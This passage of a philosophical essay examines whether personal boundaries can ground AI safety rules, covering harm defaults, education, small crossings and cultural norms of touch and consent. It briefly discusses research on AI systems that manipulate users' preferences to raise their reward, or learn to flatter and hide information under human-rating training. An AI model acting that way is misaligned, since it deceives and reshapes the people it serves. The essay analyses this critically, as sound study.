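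A rival account, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), replaces the default action with a default level of utility, but someone still has to choose the default. Whether Batman harms a waiter by not tipping depends on whether a tip is the default, and the paper accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the right default for euthanasia.

The measured harm depends heavily on which default is chosen, as in the case of the AI system that takes over the economy and then stops all maintenance. If the default is that the system does nothing, its action is identical to the default, so the measure gives a harm of exactly zero even though everyone starves. The harm is about as large as it could be if the default is instead that the system keeps the machines running.

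One proposal from the forum discussions starts from a default of leaving people alone and adds whatever duties the parties have agreed to. Under this proposal, an AI system that promised to run the economy would do wrong by stopping. This works for the clerk and the doctor, but it doesn't cover a system that made itself indispensable without promising anything.

The law provides a better model for this case. In the House of Lords, Brandon said that a hospital which receives an unconscious patient thereby undertakes his care and has a duty to treat him. The duty doesn't depend on anyone having obtained a promise. A safety rule could similarly require any AI system that takes over something people depend on to keep it going until they can manage without the system. The system's designers would have to estimate how long people would need to take the work back, and should do so before the handover,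 while some people still know how to do it. The rule would also cover insulin and the electricity for ventilators, which are missing from Dalrymple's short list of food, water and air.

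## Education: crossings that change the person who would consent

People who look back on their schooling judge it by values that the schooling helped to form, whereas a patient who wakes after an emergency amputation can usually judge the surgeon's decision by the values she had before the accident. A surgeon can also tell a patient roughly what will happen to her, but nobody can explain to a pupil what it is like to understand algebra without teaching him algebra. And much of the most important teaching happens to children too young to consent to it.

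By Critch's and Dalrymple's measures, ordinary lessons hardly cross a boundary, since they reach the child through the eyes and ears. But a few years of lessons can change a person more than most surgery does, and people generally want them to. In the blog post *Featured Philosop-her*, the philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan calls this the liberal dilemma of childrearing. Raising children seems to consist largely of shaping their values, yet people are usually suspicious of imposing their own idea of a good life on someone else.

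### The child's right to an open future

If a child can't consent, one could try to protect the future adult who can. In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", which includes rights such as freedom of religion that a small child can't yet exercise but adults can violate in advance. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) quotes his example of a two-month-old baby. Cutting off the baby's legs would violate its right to walk down the pavement, even though it can't walk yet.

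Feinberg's test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at around 14. According to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, the parents argued that secular education could eventually destroy their culture, while Feinberg thought they were severely limiting their children's choice of life and career. Bandman (2001) notes in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* that a 15-year-old girl in the case had no right to decide for herself.

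The main objection to Feinberg is that every upbringing closes some futures. A child who goes to an ordinary high school loses the chance to grow up Amish. In one of Millum's examples, a church accepts only people it baptised as infants, and Graeme refuses to let it baptise his baby daughter. In another, Shamina takes a job in a different city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Both parents have closed off something their child might later have wanted, but neither seems to have violated the child's rights.

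Most philosophers who cite Feinberg think a child's right to an open future requires only a reasonable range of options. That reading needs a way to decide which options matter, and Millum finds none in Feinberg's article. He also thinks the example of cutting off a baby's legs is misleading, because doing so is already an assault and because it destroys a capacity, whereas a lack of music lessons only removes an option.

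The future adult's right to choose also does not imply that nobody may choose for the child now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it even if he would refuse tomorrow, because respecting his autonomy means respecting what he decides now. A baby has not yet made any decision to respect. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, concludes that there is no compelling argument for a distinctive right of this kind, and that the child's interests and other, uncontroversial rights can support any justified claims people make about it.

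These criticisms seem right, but they matter less for a safety rule than for a theory of parenting. Millum accepts that children have a claim to develop the capacity to make their own decisions, and objects only that this settles few real disputes. A safety rule could forbid an AI tutor to do anything that makes a pupil less able to think for herself, and leave the rest, such as whether she takes music lessons, to parents and schools. This would still leave a gap, since a tutor could instil racial prejudice in a child without making her any less able to reason.

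### Agreeing to become someone else

Adults face a version of the problem when they choose for themselves. The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about transformative experiences. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) describes these as experiences that radically change how people see the world, and may change what they most value, in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. Examples include having a child and joining the army. Paul asks whether imagining what such an experience is like can ever give someone a reason to have it. If you can't imagine it accurately, you can't compare it with staying as you are. And if it will change your values, it is unclear which values to use in the comparison.

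Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician could have told her the risks of a natural birth and let her weigh them by what she cared about. A recruiting officer can't do quite the same for a recruit. He can report that most soldiers come to value discipline, but the recruit wants to know whether that change would be good, and the soldiers who could tell him already value discipline.

The recruit can still give informed consent to a good deal. If O'Neill is right that people consent to descriptions, he can consent to "two years of training that will probably change what you care about", which is accurate. He can find out how the instructors work, how to leave, and what people who left think of the training. He can also knowingly accept the risk of becoming someone he would now dislike. But he can't understand the result before he agrees to it, so his consent depends heavily on his freedom to stop, and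 after six months the training has already influenced how he would make that decision.

### The grateful graduate and the happy clown

Parents and teachers often justify themselves with a prediction: "You'll thank me one day." Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, points out that people reason like this all the time, and often well. She once stayed in to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she knew she would be glad the next day. Adapted to a pupil, her analysis of the argument goes like this:

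1. If we teach her this, she will later be glad that we did.
2. Her gladness will be reasonable and won't rest on misleading evidence.
3. If she will reasonably prefer something later, when she is in no worse a position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable, then it is right to prefer it on her behalf now.
4. So we should teach her this.

Howard tests this kind of reasoning on a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns told a television audience in Paris that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man thought this helped explain why good young clowns had become scarce. He is as grateful as any graduate, so the first premise is true of him too.

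Harman's second premise excludes some cases, such as a drug that warps your perceptions so that you happily make terrible choices. But the clown isn't obviously confused. He knows what his father did and what he lost because of it, and he values the life it led to. Anyone who dismisses his opinion but relies on the graduate's has to say that his upbringing made him a worse judge of how to treat a child, and that her education didn't make her a worse judge.

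Justifying teaching by the pupil's later gratitude is circular, because that gratitude counts only if the teaching improved the pupil's judgement rather than damaging it, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. If the pupil's later opinion settles that question, indoctrination is justified whenever it succeeds. An independent standard could settle it instead, but then we could apply that standard to the teaching directly, without predicting anyone's gratitude.

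Harman also notes that predicted gladness can support two incompatible choices. Suppose parents are deciding whether to give their deaf baby, Stevie, a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. He will probably grow up to be glad of their choice either way, because if they refuse the implant he will probably come to value Deaf culture. Harman thinks it is worse to be deaf, and Howard disagrees, but both reject the argument from gladness. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman adds that someone may reasonably be glad to have become who she is even if the alternative would have been better for her. People are attached to the lives they have, so even reasonable gladness is weak evidence that someone chose well for them.

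Howard's remedy is to consider the person's attitudes in all the relevant futures. A Fratellini boy with unbroken legs would presumably have been glad of them too. His gladness then gives his father no reason to choose either way, leaving only the injury to the child to consider. The comparison favors learning to read much more clearly, because people who learned are generally glad they did, while many who never learned wish they had. Researchers could check such claims to some extent by asking people with different upbringings. The comparison doesn't settle Stevie's case, though, and it could mislead in an isolated community whose members look down on reading.

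### Judging the method, or keeping a way out

Another approach is to judge the teacher's method and ignore the pupil's later opinion. Millum says it would generally be wrong to hypnotise someone without consent to remove his desire for whisky, but not wrong to put him off it by explaining the evidence that links heavy drinking to cancer. This resembles Douglas's test of whether a mental change responds to reasons, and it works fairly well for adults. Small children learn much less through reasons. A two-year-old may stop biting because her father looks cross, long before she understands why biting is wrong. By a strict test of method, the father acted wrongly, and a looser test would need a list of acceptable ways to influence a toddler.

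One could instead require that pupils be able to reject later what they learned. Schools can help make this possible, for example by introducing pupils to people who disagree with their teachers and teaching them to check claims. The requirement has to apply to values and beliefs more than to skills, since nobody can simply decide to lose the ability to read.

It is also hard to verify from results, since hardly anyone who learns arithmetic later rejects it, but hardly anyone leaves some sects either. The difference shows in what happens to people who try to leave, such as whether they lose their families or income. An AI tutor couldn't do much about a family's threats, but its designers could forbid it to make threats of its own, including acting hurt when a pupil prefers another teacher.

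### No Bayes' theorem for preferences

Critch calls these changes preference plasticity. He considers letting someone else change your preferences a profound vulnerability, and therefore a kind of boundary opening. There are good rules for when beliefs should change. Bayes' theorem, for example, gives how strongly you should believe a claim after seeing new evidence, based on what you believed before and how likely the evidence was if the claim was true. If there were a similar rule for preferences, people could ask AI systems to respect it. Critch doesn't offer one, and he asks where it could come from other than the preferences people already have.

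The third premise in the argument about gratitude would have been a rule of this kind. Harman compares it with a principle some philosophers accept for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will reasonably be 80% sure of something, you should be 80% sure of it today, because your later self is an expert compared with you. A later self with different desires may have learned something, or she may just want different things.

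Critch doesn't conclude that people should keep this boundary closed. Agents with the same preferences find it easier to get along, and he thinks people's habit of picking up values from those around them, however carelessly, helps to hold society together. He compares this with an embryo, whose cells open and close channels to their neighbours and together build a body. He hopes the principles behind this process will show when people should let others influence them. The comparison is limited, though, because the cells of an embryo share nearly all their genes and survive or die together, whereas a pupil and a company that sells tutoring may have quite different interests.

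### AI systems that change their users

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem mathematically. Designers usually train an AI system to maximise a fixed reward, which scores each action aₜ by the state of the world before and after it. In their model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions:

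R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The system's actions can change θ, so the same action may score well by the person's later state of mind and badly by their earlier one.

In their main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first he hates this, so the first exposure scores −100. Afterwards he loves it, so each further exposure scores 100. If the designers add up Bob's reactions at each moment, a system that plans at least three steps ahead gets the highest total by converting him.

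Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can fit different stories, and that in some of them the influence seems desirable. Suppose the system is a music teacher, and Bob is a bored child who comes to love the violin. If the numbers are the same, the formal description doesn't distinguish the violin lessons from the conspiracy theories.

They compare eight ways to decide whose judgement counts, and find a serious drawback in each.

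| Who judges the system's actions? | Main drawback |
| --- | --- |
| The user at each moment | The system may gain by making users easier to please |
| The user at the end | The earlier user's objections don't count at all |
| The user at the start | The system may lock in preferences the user would have outgrown |
| The user as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help users to develop better than that |
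| The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| The user at each moment, with no planning ahead | The system is less capable, and may still influence users, as clickbait does |
| One standpoint that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which standpoint that is |
| Every standpoint the user could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

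Letting the user judge at the end is retrospective endorsement. Carroll and colleagues think it gives a system even more licence to influence people than adding up their reactions at each moment. They compare it to the standard method of training language models on human ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model trained this way may learn to win approval by flattering people or hiding information.

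The last row of the table requires endorsement from both the earlier and the later standpoint. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π (a way of choosing actions) unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach.

EU_θ is the total score the person would expect to give in state of mind θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Spanish lessons for an adult who asked for them would probably pass, but converting Bob fails because his original self objects.

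This is the best of the repairs for adults, but it works badly for children. A six-year-old who hates spelling could veto learning to spell. If designers ignore young children's standpoints to avoid this, only the standpoints that the teaching helps to produce remain, and the circularity returns. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a child, because children don't develop natural preferences if nobody raises them. For an AI tutor, a sensible comparison might be the school the child would otherwise attend.

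Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definitive standard exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without one. Designers can at least avoid rewarding a tutor for its pupils' gratitude. They could reward it for results in examinations that other people set, so that it would gain less from changing what pupils admire. They would still have to watch how it got those results, since it might frighten pupils into studying harder.

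## Small and borderline crossings

Years of schooling can change someone profoundly yet barely count as a boundary crossing. Breathing out in a shared room counts as one because some of the carbon dioxide enters other people's lungs without passing through their perception, even though it changes nothing anyone cares about. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* raised the breathing example, also asked about feeding someone a little ethanol and then a lot, and found it hard to think of one compelling rule for all these cases. A ban on crossing boundaries needs a criterion that permits breathing out and prohibits poisoning.

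### What "vague" can mean

People who complain that personal boundaries are vague may mean that there is no sharp cut-off. Philosophers illustrate this with the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something into a heap, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. The same reasoning applies to ethanol. A drop in someone's food doesn't poison them, and one more drop never seems to make the difference, but a pint can kill them.

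People can also disagree about where a line belongs, even if everyone's line is sharp. Scotland and England both set exact drink-driving limits, but in 2014 Scotland lowered its limit from 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood to 50, while England kept 80.

Or there may be a line that nobody knows. A guest with a peanut allergy can eat some amount safely, but perhaps neither the guest nor the cook knows how much. The philosopher Timothy Williamson similarly thinks that some exact number of grains makes a heap, although we can't find out which.

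These faults need different remedies. If there is no sharp cut-off, a designer can pick any point in the grey area, preferably a cautious one, because nobody has much reason to prefer a neighbouring point. If the cut-off is unknown, the remedy is research, or a safety margin until the research is done. If people disagree about where the line should be, the problem is more serious, because any line the designer picks will favour one side.

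A person's boundary can form and fade gradually. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* suggested that a person has no boundary just before conception and a full one at perhaps 10, 15 or 20, and that a dying person may lose agency over years. A safety rule can deal with much of this by giving everyone full bodily protection from birth until death. That doesn't settle how to treat a fetus, but people disagree about fetuses mainly because they have different moral views, which a sharper definition of "boundary" wouldn't change.

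The example of the breath has none of these faults. The breath clearly crosses a boundary and is clearly permissible. The ban gives the wrong result here because it treats all crossings alike.

### Exhaust, smoke and a chip of stone

Followers of John Locke, who treat people's rights over their bodies and property as natural and very strong, have usually wanted governments to leave people alone. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that these theories have quite different implications when applied to pollution. If nobody may cross your boundary without your permission, nobody may send smoke into your lungs, and a theory meant to protect liberty prohibits many ordinary activities.

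*Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016), a blog post, gives the example of backing a car out of the driveway. A few particles of exhaust settle in your neighbour's lungs, and if she refuses to allow this, you may not drive. Lighting an oil lamp raises the same problem. The post's subtitle says that this isn't only a problem for libertarians. It also arises for anyone who wants AI systems not to cross people's boundaries, since a delivery robot sheds particles from its tyres and a data centre gives off heat.

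*Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel 2012) describes an imaginary pollutant whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. Cars, lawnmowers and toaster manufacturing all emit it. If the size of the harm makes no difference, making one person itch takes as much social good to justify as removing one person's spare kidney. The pollutant affects a great many people, so hardly anything could justify emitting it.

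Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka accept that, on the fullest possible account of self-ownership, you violate someone's rights if you accidentally send up a chip of stone while putting out a dangerous fire and it lightly flicks their hand a hundred yards away. They expect most libertarians to reject this, so they suggest possible exceptions for crossings that are improbable, trivial or not reasonably foreseeable, or that bring enormous benefits to others. Sobel complains that these exceptions have nothing in common except that they remove awkward cases.

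### Elbow room and compensation

Eric Mack replies that a sensible account of rights has to leave people "moral elbow room" to exercise them, so a little smoke from a barbecue in your own garden doesn't wrong your neighbour. This seems right as far as it goes, since a right to use your own body would be worthless if breathing violated everyone else's rights.

It is hard to say how much room people need. The commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* who mentioned the baby also imagines two people locked in a tiny closet, where neither can keep any personal space. The commenter concludes that people should ask which boundaries would be effective given their situation and goals. But then the boundary depends on the goals, and people have to decide whether barbecues are worth the smoke. They could settle this by custom, but Sobel points out that libertarians can't easily rely on custom, because taxes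 they consider a violation of property are also customary.

Someone writing a rule for AI can rely on custom more comfortably. The argument from elbow room also justifies less for machines than for people. A person has to breathe and move about to have a life, whereas a delivery robot crosses boundaries only for the benefit of whoever uses it. Designers could therefore hold robots to a stricter limit than drivers, though too strict a limit would lead people to go back to driving and produce more exhaust.

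Nozick wanted to prohibit people from breaking someone's arm even if they paid for it afterwards, but he thought a polluting activity could go ahead if those who benefited compensated those it harmed. That works for most neighbours, but not for Sobel's version of the billionaire Howard Hughes, who is so afraid of contamination that he would accept no payment, or only an extravagant one, for a trace of pollution in his air. If compensation has to satisfy Hughes by his own standards, he can stop everyone else from driving. Compensation may also be impossible to deliver. Before modern transport, people who lit fires sometimes couldn't reach everyone the smoke might affect.

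### How likely does a crossing have to be?

Most dangerous activities carry only a risk of crossing a boundary. A plane flying over your house probably won't crash into it, but it could. Nozick asked how probable a crossing must be before imposing the risk is itself a violation, and saw that this question is hard to answer within a theory of strict rights.

An exemption for actions with small enough expected harm may be too narrow to cover ordinary driving. Nozick noted that in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even "a penny or a pin" violates someone's rights. If we value a life at £10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected cost of one penny. An exemption too small to cover the theft of a penny is therefore also too small to cover that risk, and ordinary driving may well carry a greater risk.

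Sobel observes that if we instead exempted low probabilities of any harm, a government could hold a lottery to decide whose organs to take without infringing anyone's rights, as long as each person's chance of losing was low enough. A cut-off would also make a tiny increase in risk that crosses it matter more than the much larger risk below it. It would also ignore how many people are at risk. A chemical with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing each person who inhales it is nearly harmless if one person inhales it, but will kill one person on average if a billion do.

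Nozick also mentions Charles Fried's suggestion that people might each accept small risks from others in return for permission to impose similar risks. Railton objects that people impose very unequal risks on one another. An AI system is an extreme case, since it could put millions of people at risk but has no body for them to endanger in return. Its owners could offer something else, such as insurance, but that would again be compensation rather than an exchange of risks.

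Another approach is to judge a crossing by how carefully the person acted. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, defends a right against risks that others impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally. On this view, a careful driver with a well-maintained car wrongs nobody, though the exhaust is the same as before. This fits how people usually judge accidents, but it requires a standard of reasonable care. Drivers have one because courts and insurers have dealt with crashes for a century. Much of what AI systems do is too new to have such a standard.

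### An influence of 0.007 bits

Critch's infiltration measures how much knowing the environment helps predict a person's next state when their present state and perceptions are already known. It might seem a more objective way to separate small crossings from large ones, and a simple example shows how well it works.

Suppose a woman has to press one of two buttons, and a device can affect her brain without her noticing. The device contains a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of her present state. With probability q, her press copies the bit. Otherwise she chooses as if by tossing a separate fair coin. The device is the only outside influence on her.

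Her press matches the bit whenever she copies it, and half the time when she doesn't, so the probability of a match is

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

The binary entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures, in bits, how uncertain you are about an event of probability p. If you don't know the device's bit, you are uncertain about her press by one full bit. If you do know it, the remaining uncertainty is H((1 + q)/2). Infiltration is the difference:

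Infil = 1 − H((1 + q)/2).

| Probability of copying, q | How often her press matches the bit | Infiltration (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The measure rises smoothly, with no jump where a nudge turns into control. A strict ban would prohibit any value above zero, even 0.007 bits, and no real person's surroundings could meet that standard. Critch calls boundaries approximate and gives no threshold. Dalrymple's safety plan similarly requires only that its measurements stay near zero. Someone has to decide how near, without guidance from the formula.

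The formula also leaves out whether she wants the influence. For a given q, the infiltration is the same whether the device is a magnetic coil she agreed to wear for an experiment or one a stranger hid in her hat.

Infiltration can mislead even as a measure of size. For small values of q, it is roughly 0.72q², so halving the influence divides the score by four. If ten million voters would otherwise choose between two candidates at random, and a device affects them all with the same bit at q = 0.01, each voter's infiltration is only about 0.00007 bits. But the favoured candidate can expect to win by about 100,000 votes, while chance alone would typically produce a margin of a few thousand. Real voters don't choose at random, but a limit on each person's infiltration could still miss an effect that matters a great deal to all of them.

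The result also depends on how we combine measurements from different moments. Suppose we measure once a second for a day. If the device controls the woman completely for one second and leaves her alone otherwise, her average infiltration is about 0.00001 bits. A constant influence at q = 0.1 gives an average of 0.007 bits, about 600 times higher. If we take the maximum instead, the second of complete control scores 1 bit and the constant influence still scores 0.007. Critch allows either method. The choice between them depends on whether a second of complete control is worse than a day of slight influence, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

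### Narrow or wide

A critic commenting on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* thinks no choice of boundary will work. If the boundary is narrow, the critic expects that people could easily name several ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing it. Another commenter gives the examples of isolating a person and killing their family.

The critic says that a boundary wide enough to prevent all this becomes unworkable once other people have similar boundaries. The critic imagined someone claiming an entire US state as their boundary. If everyone in Ohio claimed Ohio, they would violate one another's boundaries through ordinary acts such as getting out of bed. People would need some idea of implied consent to say which crossings were acceptable, and the boundary itself would not help them decide.

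The critic makes the stronger claim that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful for analysis and come close to guaranteeing safety. Another commenter replied that the critic had asserted this about every possible definition without proving it. The reply is fair, but given the examples, anyone who thinks a suitable definition exists has the burden of showing it. The same commenter expected that designers would eventually have to work out from each being which interactions it would accept, which largely concedes the point about wide boundaries.

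The argument about narrow boundaries seems correct, but it is a problem only for people who expect the boundary to guarantee safety by itself. A boundary at the skin doesn't protect anyone from bereavement or loneliness, but prohibiting stabbing is still useful.

The argument about wide boundaries overstates the role of consent. A sleeping baby has done nothing to show that she accepts her parents' carbon dioxide, and a man who is out when his neighbour lights a barbecue has done nothing to show that he accepts the smoke. A general exception for ordinary contact, like the one English courts now use for jostling, permits these crossings. The boundary still matters, because it determines who has to justify themselves. Someone whose smoke enters your lungs needs the exception to cover it, and if the smoke is thick enough, it won't. But the critic is right that a list of exceptions would then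 settle most everyday cases, and the list comes from custom, not from measuring where people's boundaries are.

### Giving crossings different weights

Sobel thinks defenders of self-ownership should let the strength of a right depend on what is at stake. For example, an infringement might be permissible only if it does at least 20 times as much good as harm. To save a life, you could then take someone's tennis racket without asking, but not their kidney. Normal flights and some pollution would also be permissible. The number 20 is only an illustration, and Sobel accepts that no single number would fit everyone's intuitions. Sobel similarly concludes in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* that protection should depend on how serious the harm is.

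Nicola Mulkeen objects that if valuable activities can outweigh minor crossings, rights may end up less important than social utility, which defenders of rights wanted to avoid. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* discusses her objection. For humans this seems bearable, because requiring benefits to be more than 20 times the harm still protects people from being sacrificed for slightly larger gains. It is more worrying in a powerful AI system. If the system expects to cure a common cancer, the benefit may be more than 20 times the harm of almost any experiment on an unwilling patient. Critch's objection to setting a finite penalty for leaving the scope of a task applies here too. The system would also have to measure harms and benefits, so it would need much of the theory of value that a rule about boundaries was supposed to replace.

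One commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* proposed a different kind of weighting. The commenter thinks friendships, companies and cities also have boundaries, and wants a formula that adds them up but gives individual humans most of the weight. When someone asked why designers shouldn't specify that weighting by hand, the commenter accepted this as a backstop but worried about what would happen to dogs and to people outside the group the designers chose to protect. This weighting concerns whose boundaries count, so it wouldn't help decide how much smoke is too much.

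### Prohibiting only gross crossings

A simpler rule would prohibit serious crossings absolutely and ignore the rest. This suits Dalrymple's original aim of preventing catastrophe, and no promised benefit could justify an exception. Some cases would still be borderline, but designers could set the limit well below the level at which anyone gets hurt.

Small crossings can add up, however. A commenter imagined an AI system that releases a harmless amount of toxic gas, but a billion such systems would make the planet uninhabitable. Sobel distinguishes a limit on how much each person may impose from a limit on how much each person may have imposed on them. The second would solve this problem, but what one system may do would then depend on what all the others have done. Radiation workers similarly wear a badge that records their total dose. AI systems would need a shared record for each pollutant,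 and someone would have to decide which system stops first.

Ignoring small crossings would also permit an intruder to inject a sleeping person with a harmless drop of saline. Otsuka's version of self-ownership helps identify what this approach overlooks, because it prohibits intentionally using people as a means by forcing them to sacrifice life, limb or labour. Sobel objects that this prohibition is too weak on its own. It doesn't forbid blowing up your house when you know that the explosion will also destroy part of your neighbour's body, because you aren't using your neighbour as a means.

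But the two limits work fairly well together. A rule could prohibit all gross crossings, and also prohibit small ones when the plan depends on affecting the person's body. To check the second part, designers could ask whether the plan would work just as well if the person weren't there. A drive to the shops would, since it doesn't depend on affecting the neighbour's lungs, but the injection wouldn't. The explosion passes this test but is prohibited as a gross crossing. A tap on the shoulder fails the test, so the rule would still need an exception for customary contact.

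This view gives reasonable results for carbon dioxide and alcohol. Breathing out near other people is permissible because the carbon dioxide they inhale is a small side effect, but sealing someone in a room until the carbon dioxide makes them pass out is not. Secretly adding a little ethanol to a guest's drink to relax them is a violation even if it does no harm, because the plan depends on affecting their body. Serving them a cake made with vanilla extract is not a violation, since the alcohol is incidental, unless the cook knows that they avoid even traces of alcohol. Giving a guest a lot of ethanol is a violation whatever the purpose, unless they knowingly choose to drink it.

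### Letting the law choose

The same reader suggested building AI systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects, partly because this would make the systems easier to deploy. The law is good at handling cases with no sharp cut-off. American workplace rules, for instance, limit carbon dioxide to an average of 0.5% of the air over an eight-hour shift. A level of 0.51% isn't different in kind, but employers need a number and this one is safe enough.

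Many legal limits are less exact. Eagle (2008) explains in *The Role of Common Law in Defining and Protecting the Environment* that landowners have for centuries used nuisance law to complain about a neighbour's "unreasonable interference" with their land. A judge can apply that phrase to a smell that no legislator thought of. A machine would have to predict the judge's ruling, which is possible but harder to verify than a gas meter reading.

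Exact limits have their own weakness when machines follow them. Few people try to fill a room with as much carbon dioxide as the rules allow, so the air is usually much better than the law requires. But an AI system that saves money on ventilation has a reason to go right up to 0.5% and stay there. Designers could set a lower limit for machines, or penalize the system for every increase below the limit. A penalty would bring back some of Sobel's weighing, but only for crossings that were already small.

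## Differences between cultures

A limit on carbon dioxide can be much the same in Seoul and Los Angeles because people's lungs are much the same, but there is no similar shared basis for deciding how close a stranger may stand, or whether a doctor may tell a dying woman's son about her cancer before telling her. If personal boundaries depend on where people grew up, a short rule about them may just contain the customs of whoever wrote it. How serious this problem is depends partly on how much cultures differ.

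### How close people stand

In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the world into "contact" and "noncontact" cultures. He thought people stood closer and touched more in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries than in northern Europe, North America and Asia. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) compared 8,943 people in 42 countries. Participants imagined being one of two figures drawn above a scale from 0 to 220 cm and marked how close the other could come while they still felt comfortable talking. On average they wanted to be 135.1 cm from a stranger, 91.7 cm from an acquaintance and 31.9 cm from someone they were close to.

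The average distance people preferred varied by over a metre depending on their relationship with the other person. Countries differed too, but how they differed depended on the relationship. A country's preferred distance from strangers correlated much more strongly with its preferred distance from acquaintances (0.69) than with its preferred distance from loved ones (0.38). In warmer countries, people let strangers come closer but kept loved ones further away. According to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017), Romanians preferred the greatest distance from strangers but one of the smallest from people they knew well.

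The Romanian result is shaky because the sample had only 56 people and 48 of them were women, who generally preferred more distance from strangers than men did. The study also measured what people say they prefer, which may differ from how they behave.

*Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation* (Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 305 students in Madrid, Trento and Nagasaki watched figures, including a robot, approach on a screen. The Japanese students tolerated closer approaches than the Spaniards and Italians, the reverse of what Hall's grouping would predict. However, the groups weren't well matched, since 70% of the Japanese students were men but only 31% of the Italians. Iandolo and colleagues suggest that norms about closeness in person may not carry over to screens. If so, designers can't assume that an on-screen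 assistant should follow the customs for human visitors.

### Where people may touch

Suvilehto, Glerean and colleagues (2015), in *Topography of social touching depends on emotional bonds between humans*, asked 1,368 people in Finland, France, Italy, Russia and the United Kingdom to colour the areas on body outlines where a partner, aunt, stranger or other person could touch them. Partners could touch almost anywhere, while strangers could touch only the hands. People allowed touch over a larger area when the emotional bond was stronger, and the bond accounted for an average of 54% of the variation in area across the five countries.

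The countries differed mainly in how much touching people allowed overall. On a ten-point scale of emotional bond, the British trend line reached zero touching at about 2, while the other countries' lines reached it at 0.5 or less. Finns allowed more touching than Italians, which surprised the Finnish and Italian researchers.

The figure of 54% makes people look more predictable than they are because it comes from averages, such as the average of all the Italian answers about aunts, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching* (Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues, 2019) compared 386 British and 255 Japanese participants and also analysed the individual answers. In that analysis, emotional bond accounted for 8.6% of the variation in the area others could touch, the pleasantness of being touched for 11.3%,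 and culture for 0.4%. About 80% of the variation remained unexplained.

But the total area can hide differences that matter to the person being touched. Japanese participants were more willing to let female relatives touch their legs and bottoms, and British participants were more willing to let them touch their faces. These differences partly cancel out in the total. Japanese women also let men touch much less of their bodies than they let women in the same relationship to them.

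In the largest study of this kind, *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies*, Sun, Spadaro and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 42,756 people to think of their closest friend, an acquaintance, a stranger or an enemy. Participants said how comfortable they would be with contact with that person, such as sitting with their legs touching or drinking from the same bottle. Differences between societies accounted for about 3% of the variation in comfort and 7% of the variation in whether people would touch when greeting. In every society, people were more comfortable with contact the more they valued the other person's welfare.

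Knowing which society someone lives in would reduce your typical error in guessing their comfort with contact by only about 1.5%. The study's design makes this figure a little low, because asking some people about friends and others about enemies creates a lot of variation within each society. Society could account for a larger share of the variation among people asked about strangers, for example. Culture may also affect how touch feels. *Is cultural context the crucial touch?* (2025), a study of women in South Africa and the United Kingdom, found that cultural context strongly affected how participants responded to the speed and location of a touch.

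Still, these results suggest that a care robot could reasonably start with the hands, the one place where participants in all six countries with body maps generally accepted a stranger's touch, and ask before touching anywhere else. If it relied on national habits instead of asking, it would often be wrong.

### Who may consent

Cultures differ more on medical decisions. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. It asked whether a doctor should tell a patient that they have metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). Among the African Americans, 88% said yes, compared with 87% of the European Americans, 65% of the Mexican Americans and 47% of the Korean Americans.

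By a rough calculation from these percentages, ethnicity accounts for about 14% of the variation in answers, several times the share Sun and colleagues found for comfort with contact. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the researchers attributed the differences mainly to cultural and religious beliefs, not simply to education, income or years spent in the United States.

Yet knowing a patient's ethnicity would hardly have helped a doctor guess their view. A doctor who assumed that everyone in the survey favoured telling the patient would have been right 72% of the time, compared with 73% for one who assumed that each person shared the majority view of their ethnic group. The Korean Americans were almost evenly divided, so either assumption about them would have been wrong about half the time. Blackhall's team advised doctors to ask patients whether they want to receive information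 and make decisions themselves or leave this to their families.

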